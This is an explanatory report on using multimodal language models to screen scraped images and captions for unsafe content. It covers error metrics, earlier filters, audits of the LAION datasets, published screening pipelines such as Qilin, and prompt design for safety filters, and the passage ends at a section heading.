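# Multimodal language models as a first-pass safety filter on scraped images and text

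## What is a first-pass safety filter for, and what came before language models?

A first-pass safety filter is an automated screen that runs over every item in a collection before any person looks at it. It flags some items as unsafe and passes the rest. Dataset builders have used such filters for as long as they have collected more from the web than they could review. Many now use a vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text and answers in text.

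Suppose a team wants to publish four million scraped public posts, most of them a photograph or a meme with a caption, as a dataset for research on humour. At five seconds a post, one person working full time would need more than two and a half years to see them all, which makes manual review impractical. A small collection doesn't need a filter because people can check every post. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) paid participants to send in social media posts, reviewed each one by hand, and removed those with graphic violence or sexual content.

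The team's first worry is the dataset itself, because a model trained on it will reproduce some of what it contains. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares models trained on 400 million captioned web images with models trained on 2 billion. When tested on a standard set of face photographs, the models trained on the larger dataset showed worse negative stereotypes. The larger dataset also had a higher rate of hateful captions, but the comparison cannot show that those captions caused the stereotypes, because the rest of the dataset grew too.

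Checking posts can also expose people to distressing material. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at a company that employs about 200, and 24.4 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range for psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, who scored much the same as those who saw it more rarely. A single survey can only show an association, and professional moderators see more of this material than a research assistant would. Still, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, cite earlier reports of similar problems, including symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A filter can reduce exposure for reviewers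 who check the items it passes, but it can increase exposure for those who check flagged items, since they may see little except harmful material.

The remaining reason is legal. Most countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a team whose scraper saves images to disk may possess some without knowing it. Teams therefore have reason to screen early and to treat CSAM differently from content they merely prefer to leave out, such as crude jokes.

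### What the model receives, and what it looks for

For each post, the VLM receives the image, the caption and an instruction. The instruction contains the policy, which is the set of written rules for what counts as unsafe, including exceptions, and it specifies the format of the answer. An image encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another component turns the words of the caption and instruction into lists of numbers. The language model processes all these lists together and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. An answer might be "unsafe; violence; the photo shows a man bleeding from a head wound". With a different instruction, the same model could describe the image or translate the caption.

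Filtering policies usually cover four harms. Explicit material means nudity and sexual acts. It is often labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"), a term some people also use for violence. Violence covers injury, gore and threats. Bias means content that stereotypes or demeans people based on race, religion, sex or other group membership. Offensive language means slurs, insults and obscenity.

A viewer can often recognise nudity or a wound from the picture alone. Bias and offensive language depend much more on who is speaking, to whom, and about what. For example, "They all look the same" is harmless under a photograph of rental cars but racist under a photograph of Korean schoolchildren. Sexual and graphic material can also require judgement, however. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and the researchers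 added rules for artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism to Bluesky's official definitions. The researchers classed sexual and graphic material as subjective, along with rudeness and intolerance.

### Counting a filter's errors

To score a filter, the team needs a human judgment to compare it with, which researchers call the reference label. Suppose the team labels 10,000 of its posts by hand and runs the filter on the same posts, with these invented results:

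| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Passed | 60 | 9,340 | 9,400 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of collected items that are truly unsafe, here 300 of 10,000, or 3 percent. *Recall* is the share of truly unsafe items that the filter flags, here 240 of 300, or 80 percent. The other 60 are misses, also called false negatives. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe, here 240 of 600, or 40 percent. The other 360 are false alarms, also called false positives.

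The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20, or about 0.53. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a filter that flagged all 10,000 posts would have an F1 of only 0.06 despite perfect recall. Accuracy is much less useful here, because a filter that flagged nothing would be right on 97 percent of posts, while the example filter is right on 95.8 percent.

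The same filter has higher precision when more of the posts are unsafe. The example filter wrongly flags 3.7 percent of safe posts. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be 90 percent instead of 40 on a collection where 30 percent of posts are unsafe. Test sets often hold a far larger share of unsafe items than a raw scrape does, so precision on one is a poor guide to precision on the other.

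### Word lists and skin detectors

For text, the simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The builders of C4, a large corpus of English web pages for training language models, dropped every page that contained any word from a public list. The list's compilers originally meant it to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocompletions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that in a sample of 100,000 excluded pages, only 31 percent fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

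The list also removed pages unevenly across dialects. It removed 42 percent of the pages that a dialect model labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English. The labels are the model's guesses, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Part of the problem is that a word list can't account for who is speaking. A reclaimed slur is less offensive when a member of the group uses it, but the list removes the page either way. The list also misses insults that contain no listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against using such lists to filter web data.

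In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied C4's blocklist to newer web pages. It removed 4.2 percent of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3 percent of those that mentioned Western men. Perspective, a toxicity classifier available as an online service, affected the groups more evenly but removed very little, between 0.11 and 0.13 percent for every group they measured.

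The first image filters detected nudity. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) describes a detector built from hand-written rules about skin and bodies. It first marked areas with the hue and smooth texture of skin. If these covered at least 30 percent of the image, it searched them for long, straight-sided shapes and tried to join the shapes into limbs, and the limbs into hips or a trunk with two thighs. If it could form either of these, it classified the image as a nude.

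The detector flagged 72 of 138 nudes and 48 of 1,401 other images, which gives a recall of 52 percent and a precision of 60 percent. The skin-detection step alone reached 86 percent recall, with about twice as many false alarms. It marked wood, animal fur, bread and off-white walls as skin. Most of the people in the nudes were white, so the recall figure is weak evidence of how well the detector works on images of other people.

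### Classifiers built on CLIP

Later detectors learned from labelled examples, and from 2021 many of them used CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Developers can use these embeddings to compare any image with any phrase, or train a small classifier on them instead of building a vision model from scratch.

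One such classifier was used on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled from a public archive of the web. They used CLIP to remove pairs whose image and caption did not match, which eliminated about 90 percent of the original 50 billion images. They also used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content, but this step later proved to have missed some CSAM. They kept and tagged other potentially offensive images. The classifier gave each image an NSFW score between 0 and 1 and marked about 3 percent of images as NSFW.

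Schuhmann and colleagues wanted the collection to support research on dataset curation, and noted that cultures disagree about what is offensive. They also warned users not to rely on the tags for a truly safe subset. Tagging lets whoever downloads the data choose the threshold. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists a strict cut-off of 0.1 for the image generator's training images. NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, part of its current toolkit for preparing training data, uses the same LAION detector and by default drops images that score above 0.5.

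LAION's figures for an earlier detector, which it replaced with the CLIP version, show how much prevalence matters. That detector caught 96.45 percent of NSFW images and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of safe ones. The test set held 1,000 images from each of five categories, three of them NSFW, so 60 percent of it was unsafe, and precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) was about 95 percent. In a scrape where 3 percent of images are unsafe, the same rates would give a precision of about 27 percent.

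LAION-5B also includes tags from Q16, a classifier that targets more than nudity. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about data that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, designed it for datasets too large to check by hand. The makers of RedCaps, for example, had checked 50,000 of its 12 million images.

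Q16 compares each new image with two embeddings, one for inappropriate images and one for acceptable ones, and assigns it to the nearer. Schramowski and colleagues first made the embeddings from two phrases they wrote by hand, then used an optimiser to adjust the embeddings directly on images that 2,716 people had rated for moral content. The best version matched those ratings 96.3 percent of the time.

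On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Q16 flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 images. Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers headed the list, which also included ticks and spiders. Q16 also flagged swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms and several misogynistic images that an earlier survey by hand had missed. Deleting everything it flagged would remove many pictures of spiders. Schramowski and colleagues advise against deletion and want people to inspect the flagged images and describe them in the dataset's documentation. The rated images included almost no explicit nudity, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) reports that Q16 does poorly on such pictures and pairs it with a separate nudity detector.

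### What Birhane and colleagues found in the LAION datasets

Two audits of the LAION collections tested how well such tags worked. In the earlier audit, *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with a coarser NSFW tag. They found 34,516 captions containing the word "desi", a term for people of South Asian origin. For 11,782 of these, the caption or web address also contained a word such as "porn" or "sex". LAION's tag rated 79 percent of those 11,782 images as unlikely to be NSFW. Some of these ratings will have been correct, because the word search also counted "hot" and "adult". Birhane and colleagues also found a class of harmless pictures with offensive captions.

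The second audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), measured hate speech in the captions. It sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier, scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The audit's "hate content rate" is the percentage of captions that score above 0.5 on any of the three. It was 0.298 percent in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger. The rate was still 12.26 percent higher in the larger dataset when the audit compared the lower end of that dataset's confidence interval with the upper end of the smaller one's. Across all of LAION-2B-en, 0.344 percent is roughly 8 million captions.

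The reason the rate rose is less certain. The larger dataset may have drawn on worse parts of the web, and LAION had also relaxed its rule for how closely image and caption must match. People also did not check the captions. One caption that scored 0.902 for hatefulness complained that Biden's spending would benefit illegal immigrants, which many readers would call political criticism. The rate is best read as a measure of what pysentimiento marks as hateful. It is useful for comparing two datasets but less reliable as an estimate of how much hateful text each contains.

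Among images that LAION's detector scored as NSFW, about 6 percent had a caption that pysentimiento rated above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24 percent of images below the NSFW threshold. But the detector flags few images, and if it flags about 3 percent, then half or more of the hateful captions accompany images that it passes. The correlation between the NSFW score and the hate score was only 0.227. Some captions described sexual violence against women next to inoffensive pictures, and a detector that receives only the picture cannot catch them.

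### What a prompted model adds

Conventional classifiers, which are smaller models that score fixed categories without taking a written policy as input, are still in use. *MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, ran three NSFW detectors and removed every image that at least one of them flagged. This removed 1.19 million images and left 118.6 million. The rule raises recall but lowers precision, which is sensible for a team with images to spare.

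A team using a prompted VLM can write its policy in words. To allow medical photographs, for example, it adds a sentence to the instruction, whereas a conventional classifier keeps the categories its makers chose until the team collects and labels new examples. A line exempting insects and arachnids might prevent Q16's errors on spiders, provided the model follows it. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image-safety model, used written definitions in this way to find unsafe training examples in LAION-400M. After a conventional classifier made a first selection, four VLMs each received the definition of a category and judged whether the image belonged to it. Only images on which all four answered yes were kept. Requiring unanimity favours precision over recall, the reverse of MONET's rule, so it suits a team collecting unsafe images better than one trying to remove them.

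A VLM can also take the image and the caption together. LAION's detector and Q16 score only images and pysentimiento scores only text, so running both kinds of filter still misses cases like the remark under the photograph of Korean schoolchildren, where neither the image nor the text is offensive alone. A VLM receives both, but whether a given model catches such a pair has to be tested.

Finally, a VLM can give a reason for its verdict. A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.83 doesn't know what to look for. If the model notes that the caption contains a slur and the picture shows a cat, the reviewer may be able to decide without opening the image. Repeated mistakes in these notes can also help identify which sentence in the policy needs rewriting. However, the note is generated text like the rest of the reply and may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

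## What does a screening pipeline look like in practice?

Qilin is a dataset of search and recommendation sessions from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform with more than 300 million monthly users. It contains nearly two million posts, or "notes", and about five million images. The paper *Qilin* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the screening and includes the prompt used.

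### Qilin from sampling to release

A team from Xiaohongshu and Tsinghua University sampled 17,576 people who had used the Xiaohongshu app on 27 November 2024 and collected the notes (posts) that those people had seen that day in search results and recommendations. Each note came with its title, text and images. Between 20 and 40 percent of the notes were videos, which the team reduced to still frames to save space and protect privacy. For videos, the image filter therefore checked only the extracted frames.

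Two models from 2024 did the first pass. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), screened titles and body text. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model half that size, screened images.

The prompt instructs the model to act as a content safety reviewer and look for pornographic or obscene material, violence, political figures, and private information about ordinary people. In images, the model also looks for portraits, meaning any real human face but not cartoon or game characters.

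A list of exceptions then allows advertising, ordinary romance, sex education, and negative emotions without violence. A note may mention an actor or an entrepreneur but not a politician. No emoji counts as pornographic. This rule is so specific that the team probably added it after seeing the model flag an emoji.

This policy suits one platform and one purpose. It has no category for bias and covers offensive language only as obscenity, so a note that demeans an ethnic group in polite words breaks no rule. Its ban on political figures would remove much of what a team studying political memes wants to collect.

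The model answers True for unsafe and False for safe, and the printed prompt specifies no other output. The image model must have received a longer prompt, because Chen and colleagues write that it also returned a short description of each image. The team first dropped every image the model had labelled as containing a real face. To further protect privacy, they then used a text-only model with 14 billion parameters to reclassify the remaining images from their descriptions.

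In this second step, a larger language model screens the image using only the smaller VLM's description. If the description of a street scene leaves out the body on the pavement, the larger model has no basis for rejecting the image. *Spook the Machine* (2026), which rates how frightening images are, has the same weakness. GPT-4o receives a text interpretation of each image and scores it from 0 to 100 for violence, sexual content, hate speech and illegal activity. A score above 50 in any category leads to rejection. The prompt tells GPT-4o to be particularly sensitive to violence combined with children, such as a child with a gun, but that only helps if the interpretation mentions both the child and the gun.

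Qilin's prompt also takes either a text or an image, not both. Neither model receives the whole post, so the pipeline cannot catch a photograph and caption that are offensive only together.

In the last step, the team selected 3,000 images, and three experts manually checked them for even minor unsafe content. The team repeated the process several times until the sample passed. It then released 1,983,938 notes and 5,006,181 images.

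Chen and colleagues report no error rate for this process. They don't say how many items the filter removed, how many unsafe images the experts found in the failed rounds, or what changed between rounds. The counts from the failed rounds would have allowed a rough estimate of how much the filter missed. If the experts had found 12 unsafe images in a random sample of 3,000, for example, about 0.4 percent of the images still in the collection at that point would have been unsafe. The final clean sample suggests that unsafe images are rare, but it cannot show that five million images contain none. Chen and colleagues describe no similar check of the text.

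### An instruction not to be too strict

Qilin's prompt ends by telling the model "Do not be too strict" and warning that marking minor issues can produce false positives. The model may leave uncertain content unflagged and should return True only when it is very sure.

This wording favours precision, but recall usually matters more in a first pass. If people review the flagged items, they can restore harmless posts, but an unsafe post that the filter misses goes into the dataset unless a later step catches it.

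If 3 percent of the four million posts in the previous section's example are unsafe, the team has 120,000 to find. A filter with 80 percent recall that flags 3.7 percent of safe posts would miss 24,000 unsafe posts and remove about 144,000 harmless ones. If a more lenient wording lowered recall to 60 percent and false alarms to 1 percent, the team would keep about 105,000 more harmless posts but publish 48,000 unsafe ones instead of 24,000. For a humour dataset of that size, the stricter wording looks better.

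Chen and colleagues, who built Qilin, had some reason to choose differently. They wanted to exclude clearly unsafe content while keeping as much valid information as possible. Their dataset records the results each user saw, so deleting a note can leave a gap in a user's results. They also describe no human review of flagged items, so nobody would have restored a harmless note. Xiaohongshu had presumably already moderated its platform, which would make unsafe notes rare, and low prevalence reduces precision. These reasons would be more persuasive with figures. The paper reports no comparison of the prompt with and without the lenient wording, so the resulting loss of recall is unknown.

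### A second model that reviews only the flags

Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, also used a second model, but placed it differently. They screened the 558,000 English image-caption pairs used to pretrain LLaVA, an open VLM, after finding some toxic images while browsing the collection by hand.

They screened the images with LlavaGuard 7B, a guard model, meaning a language model or VLM fine-tuned to judge content against a safety policy. Its nine categories are hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons or drugs, self-harm, animal cruelty, and disasters. *LlavaGuard* (2024) reports that in an audit of ImageNet, the model placed 105,000 of 1.3 million images in one of these categories. This is not a count of unsafe images, because an image can belong to a category and still be safe,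 as a photo of a rifle in a museum might be.

LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 of the LLaVA images and gave a category and a written reason for each. Kanjula and colleagues then gave these outputs to Command R+, a language model from Cohere, with a prompt they had refined using an automatic tuning tool. Command R+ confirmed 7,111 images as unsafe and cleared the other 489.

In Qilin, the second model classified images that were still in the collection, so it could catch some of the VLM's misses. Command R+ received only images that LlavaGuard had flagged, so it could reduce false alarms but couldn't catch unsafe images that LlavaGuard had passed. It also worked from LlavaGuard's written output, so if LlavaGuard described a film prop as a real wound, Command R+ would probably have confirmed the error.

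For the captions, the team used Toxic-BERT, a conventional text classifier, which marked 892 as toxic with more than 80 percent confidence. The team removed any pair whose image or caption was on the final list, a total of 7,531 pairs, or 1.3 percent of the dataset. The figures imply that 472 pairs were flagged for both image and caption, so an image filter alone would have kept the other 420 pairs with captions marked toxic, although some of those may be false alarms.

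Kanjula and colleagues do not describe a manual check of the removed or remaining pairs, and they leave the accuracy of the cleaned dataset to future work. A user of the dataset knows how many pairs three models removed, but not how many of those pairs were toxic or how many toxic pairs remain.

### Removing whatever any detector flags

The MONET pipeline used no prompted VLM for safety, but it shows where to place a compute-heavy filter and what is lost under a strict removal rule. It started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs. In the two largest sources, it first discarded small images and those with a low aesthetic score, a model's estimate of how attractive an image is. Merging the sources and removing duplicates left 121.1 million images to screen for safety.

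The pipeline first removed 1.29 million images from LAION's English collection that were missing from Re-LAION, a later release with stricter safety checks. It then removed any image flagged by at least one of the three NSFW detectors, which was about 1 percent of those remaining. These counts are a poor measure of how much NSFW material the original sources held, because most of the images were gone before the detectors ran.

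*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data the same rule can remove. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2 percent of the paper's initial 7.94 million synthetic images. Removing every image flagged by any of four safety models eliminated 14.7 percent.

They also trained image generators on the unfiltered and filtered collections and tested them with 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of which were written to elicit unsafe images. With the unfiltered collection, 20.6 percent of the outputs were unsafe. Removing the images LlavaGuard flagged, 1.2 percent of the collection, lowered this to 16.6 percent. Removing the images flagged by the other three models as well lowered it to 13.6 percent, a smaller gain that required discarding more than ten times as many images. That loss may be acceptable to a builder with images to spare but not to someone with a small collection of memes.

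After running its detectors, *MONET* searched for unsafe images they had missed, using embeddings to find the remaining images most similar to a small set of known NSFW images. Reviewers inspected the 100 nearest neighbours by hand and found nothing harmful. This is an efficient way to look for close copies and lookalikes, because reviewers spend their time on the images most likely to be harmful. However, it doesn't estimate how many unsafe images remain, and it will probably miss any kind of harm absent from the starting set. *MONET* acknowledges that no filter can guarantee perfect coverage.

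VLMs wrote new captions for MONET's images at a later stage, which took about 79 percent of the project's 175,000 GPU-hours. A one-word safety verdict needs far less computation than several long captions, but the figure helps explain why a team might discard duplicates and unusable images before running a VLM.

### Screening user uploads as they arrive

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) screened uploads as users made them, whereas the pipelines described so far screen material that a team has already collected. The dataset contains 230,000 conversations that users had with VLMs between February and September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with models and vote on their answers.

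The site ran detectors for NSFW images and CSAM before a user received any reply, and it tagged and ended conversations with sexual, hateful or violent content. Before releasing the dataset, Chou and colleagues used Google's Vision API to find and remove human faces and other identifying details. Screening at upload lets a team stop an illegal image before adding it to a research collection, which someone who downloads an existing collection cannot do.

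The text screening was uneven. When users compared two anonymous models, OpenAI's moderation service checked their prompts, and the team discarded violations. When users chose a model themselves, the service checked only prompts to proprietary models, whose providers required it. Prompts to open-source models received no text moderation, which Chou and colleagues defend as leaving the data open for later research. The same abusive prompt could therefore enter the dataset through one model but not another, and anyone counting offensive language in the data would need to know this.

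Chou and colleagues describe no human review of the screening and give no error rate. They warn that NSFW content and personal information may remain, and ask users to report any they find. These reports may help remove individual items, but they cannot show how many are left.

### When the model flags nothing

A model's safety verdicts can be reassuring without showing much about how well it screens. *JUDGE ANYTHING* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,500 queries, 100 for each of 15 tasks, covering text, images, video and audio. As a safety check, a model classified every image in the benchmark and found them all safe. Human annotators reviewed all the video and audio clips and found those safe too.

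The result is plausible because most of the material came from established benchmarks, and Pu and colleagues had already removed NSFW content from the generation tasks. But a collection with no unsafe items can't be used to measure recall, since a model that answered "safe" to every image would have produced the same result. Adding a few dozen images already known to be unsafe would have shown whether the filter could catch them. The description of the check also doesn't name the model, so another team cannot repeat it.

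### Checking a VLM's labels by hand

Several other dataset papers from 2025 and 2026 combine a VLM with manual checking. They differ most in which items people see.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) covers more of the usual harms than Qilin does. It uses a VLM to check images for illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking material. The dataset holds 76,400 images, all generated rather than scraped. People checked about 10 percent of them, mostly images with conflicting labels, and found "high agreement" with the VLM's final decisions. Conflicting labels are a good place to look for errors, but the agreement found there may not hold for the rest of the dataset. If an image's labels agree but are all wrong, reviewers will rarely see it.

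*Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) uses a random sample instead. InternVL2.5-78B, a much larger VLM than Qilin's, took over the safety review from professional annotators. The images came from a part of LAION already labelled safe, and the model checked that each was a harmless photograph of the real world. The researchers then inspected 500 random items from the finished dataset by hand. Because the items were chosen at random, their error rate is an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset, which Wukong's check cannot provide.

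*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) screened more than 4,000 memes for political bias, sexual content and discrimination by treating a commercial vision-language model's refusals and safety warnings as flags.

A team can also use the filter to find harmful material rather than remove it. *AHA-Memes* (2026), a dataset of hateful Arabic memes, used the VLM Gemma-3-12B to give 71,000 memes a preliminary label of hateful or not. The researchers then used those labels to select 5,000 memes for human annotation and increase the share of relevant ones. Annotators labeled 1,850 of the 5,000 (37 percent) as hateful, but because of how the memes were selected, this is not an estimate of prevalence in the original collection. The remaining 66,000 or so have only automatic labels, and the dataset keeps them separate from the human-checked memes. Other dataset builders could do the same, since the separation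 lets users decide how far to trust each part.

*REALEDIT* (2025) used a conventional classifier to screen all its Reddit images for explicit content. Two annotators also reviewed the test set of about 9,000 examples, which other researchers will use to compare models. They did not review the 48,000 training examples, and a classifier for explicit content is unlikely to catch a hateful meme.

*CAVE* (2025) used no safety model and filtered 1,725 Reddit images by hand for toxic, harmful and NSFW content. *MMRC* (2025) manually reviewed 87,912 conversations for personal information and removed whole conversations that contained violent or offensive material. At thirty seconds each, reading them all once would take more than 700 hours. Manual review can also start without a clear policy. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* decided to exclude graphic content only after participants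 had submitted their posts.

Some papers describe their screening too briefly for readers to assess it. *SNS-Bench-VL* (2025) states that its social media data went through "internal compliance reviews". *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) says in its safeguards statement that its data was filtered by "advanced models and human". Neither description specifies the categories screened for or how the work was divided between models and people.

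The following table compares the six pipelines whose steps are described in the most detail. None has a recall or precision figure for the complete screen.

| Pipeline | Order of steps | Model | Categories | Human role | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qilin, by Chen and colleagues | Text and image screens; removal of faces; second screen of image descriptions; expert check | Qwen2.5-14B; Qwen2-VL-7B; a 14B text-only model | Sexual or obscene content, violence, political figures, private information, faces | Three experts check 3,000 images, with repeats until a pass | None |
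| LLaVA data, by Kanjula and colleagues | Image screen; review of flagged images; caption screen; removal of listed pairs | LlavaGuard 7B; Command R+; Toxic-BERT | Nine image categories; toxic language in captions | Browsing before the screen | None; accuracy left to future work |
| *MONET* | Size and aesthetic filters; Re-LAION check; three detectors; search for similar images | Two open-source NSFW detectors and an internal classifier | NSFW images | Inspection of 100 nearest neighbours of known NSFW images | No rate; inspection found nothing harmful |
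| VisionArena, by Chou and colleagues | Image screen at upload; text screen for some chats; removal of personal data before release | NSFW and CSAM detectors; OpenAI moderation; Google Vision API | Sexual, hateful and violent content; CSAM; personal data | Users report remaining problems | None |
| Judge Anything, by Pu and colleagues | Selection from existing benchmarks; manual filtering; safety check | Unnamed | NSFW content | Annotators review all video and audio | No rate; every image judged safe |
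| Wukong, from *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* | Image generation; VLM labels; manual check | A prompted VLM | Illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment, shocking material | Check of about 10 percent, mostly conflicting labels | "High agreement" |

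## How is the model told what to flag?

Most teams tell a VLM what to flag by writing a prompt. A screening prompt usually contains a role, definitions of the categories, exceptions, an instruction for doubtful cases and an output format, as Qilin's does. Teams that need more reliable verdicts can also split the policy into simpler questions, fine-tune a model to follow written policies, or add past decisions to the prompt as examples.

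### A sample prompt, line by line

A short prompt for the dataset of four million humorous posts might read:

> 1. You screen public social media posts for a research dataset on humour. Judge the image and the caption together.
> 2. Explicit material: flag visible genitals and sexual acts. Allow medical images, paintings and sculptures.
> 3. Violence: flag open wounds, dead bodies and threats against real people. Allow scenes from films and games, and figures of speech such as "my boss will kill me".
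> 4. Bias: flag posts that demean or stereotype people because of race, religion, sex, disability or a similar trait, even if the image and the caption are each harmless alone. Allow posts that report or criticise such views.
> 5. Offensive language: flag slurs, and insults against a person. Allow swearing that targets nobody.
> 6. If you cannot tell whether a rule or an exception applies, flag the post and begin the reason with "unsure".
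> 7. Reply only in JSON, with the fields "verdict" (flag or pass), "category" and "reason" (at most 20 words).

Line 1 assigns the model a role and specifies what to judge. The second sentence is more useful, because a model that checks only the picture will pass posts whose harm depends on the caption.

Lines 2 to 5 each define one of the four harms, stating what to flag and then exempting harmless material that looks similar. *LlavaGuard* lays out its policy prompt in much the same way, with a "Should not" list and a "Can" list for each of the nine categories. Under weapons, for example, the prompt bars illegal weapons shown with intent to promote violence but allows weapons in a legal and safe context. To change the policy, a team moves an item from one list to the other.

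Bias is the hardest of the four to define, since "stereotype" leaves a lot to the model's judgement. Line 5 is clearer, but it flags every slur, including those that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. A team that wants to keep such posts has to add an exception.

Line 6 tells the model to flag doubtful posts, whereas Qilin's prompt lets it pass them. Reviewers can find these posts quickly by the word "unsure". In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) told a model to pick whichever label seemed more probable. That was reasonable for their test set, in which half the videos were harmful. In a scrape where 3 percent of posts are unsafe, the more probable label for a doubtful post will often be "safe", so the same wording would let more unsafe posts through.

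Line 7 specifies JSON, a text format that a program can read. The order of the fields matters because a VLM writes from left to right, so the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Putting "reason" first makes the model describe the post before judging it, but the program then has to wait for the whole sentence before it gets the verdict. The program should also flag any post that gets an unreadable reply.

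Longer definitions do not always help. When Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of six harm categories to a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, accuracy rose by at most 0.37 percentage points. But the prompt already contained 8 or 14 labelled examples, and the definitions mostly listed familiar harms such as insults and gambling. A model is less likely to apply a team's own exceptions correctly without being given them, so those are worth writing out.

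### Whether the model follows the policy

A model might not apply an exception written into its prompt. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PolicyShiftGuard* by showing models the same image under different policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity that a policy for a family website bars. Their benchmark contains 265 images and 2,000 image-policy combinations.

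The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of prompts in which the image is the same but the correct verdict differs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly. A model that flags all nudity regardless of the policy would be right on half the prompts but score zero.

Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Ordinary posts should be easier, because Song and colleagues chose images close to the policies' boundaries and gave the model rules for seven categories at once. All three models now have successors. A team that adds an exception should still test it on posts it covers, because a model can do well on clearly unsafe images and still fail to apply the exception.

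A dataset team could also label images the way Song and colleagues labelled their benchmark. Three VLMs recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed exposed genitals or a medical setting, without judging whether it was acceptable. A program then took the majority answer for each fact and applied the policy as a fixed rule. People who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with them 88 to 90 percent of the time. If a dataset team using this method later decided to allow medical nudity, it could change the rule without running the VLM again, provided the VLM had already recorded which images were medical.

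### How CLUE breaks a policy into questions

CLUE, a method from Meta and Rutgers University, also replaces one broad judgement with smaller questions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses pretrained VLMs without fine-tuning or labelled images. The paper's policy has 14 rules, nine about nudity and sexual poses and five about injury and death.

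CLUE first replaces vague rules with checkable ones. A language model rates each rule's objectivity from 1 to 10 and revises any rule that scores below 9 until it reaches 9. One rule, which barred images of people in swimwear or underwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way", scored 6. The revised rule, which bars legs more than 90 degrees apart, scored 9. On 100 generated images, half of them violations, accuracy rose from 74 percent with the old wording to 98 percent with the new. Users can change the 90-degree limit to suit their own policy.

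A checkable rule can still flag harmless images. CLUE's list bars every image of two people lying on a bed and touching, and every image of a person in a bath, so it would flag a father lying beside his daughter to read her a story, and a baby's first bath. Checkable rules are also harder to write for bias than for nudity, because demeaning someone's religion involves nothing as measurable as an angle. None of the 14 rules covers bias or offensive language.

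CLUE then checks one rule at a time. To avoid having the VLM check all 14, it first uses CLIP, the pair of image and text networks described earlier, to calculate the cosine similarity between the image and each rule. This measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction, and CLUE skips any rule that scores 0.22 or lower. On the test images, this step removed 67 percent of the rules and kept 96.6 percent of those that the images violated. If it removes a violated rule, the VLM never checks that rule, and the image passes unless it is flagged under another one.

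The next step splits each remaining rule into preconditions, which are simpler statements that must all be true for the image to break the rule. A rule against fatal injuries becomes three preconditions: a person or animal is visible, the body has visible, bloody injuries, and those injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. A language model does this once for each rule, and CLUE reuses the preconditions for every image.

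### Turning an answer into a score

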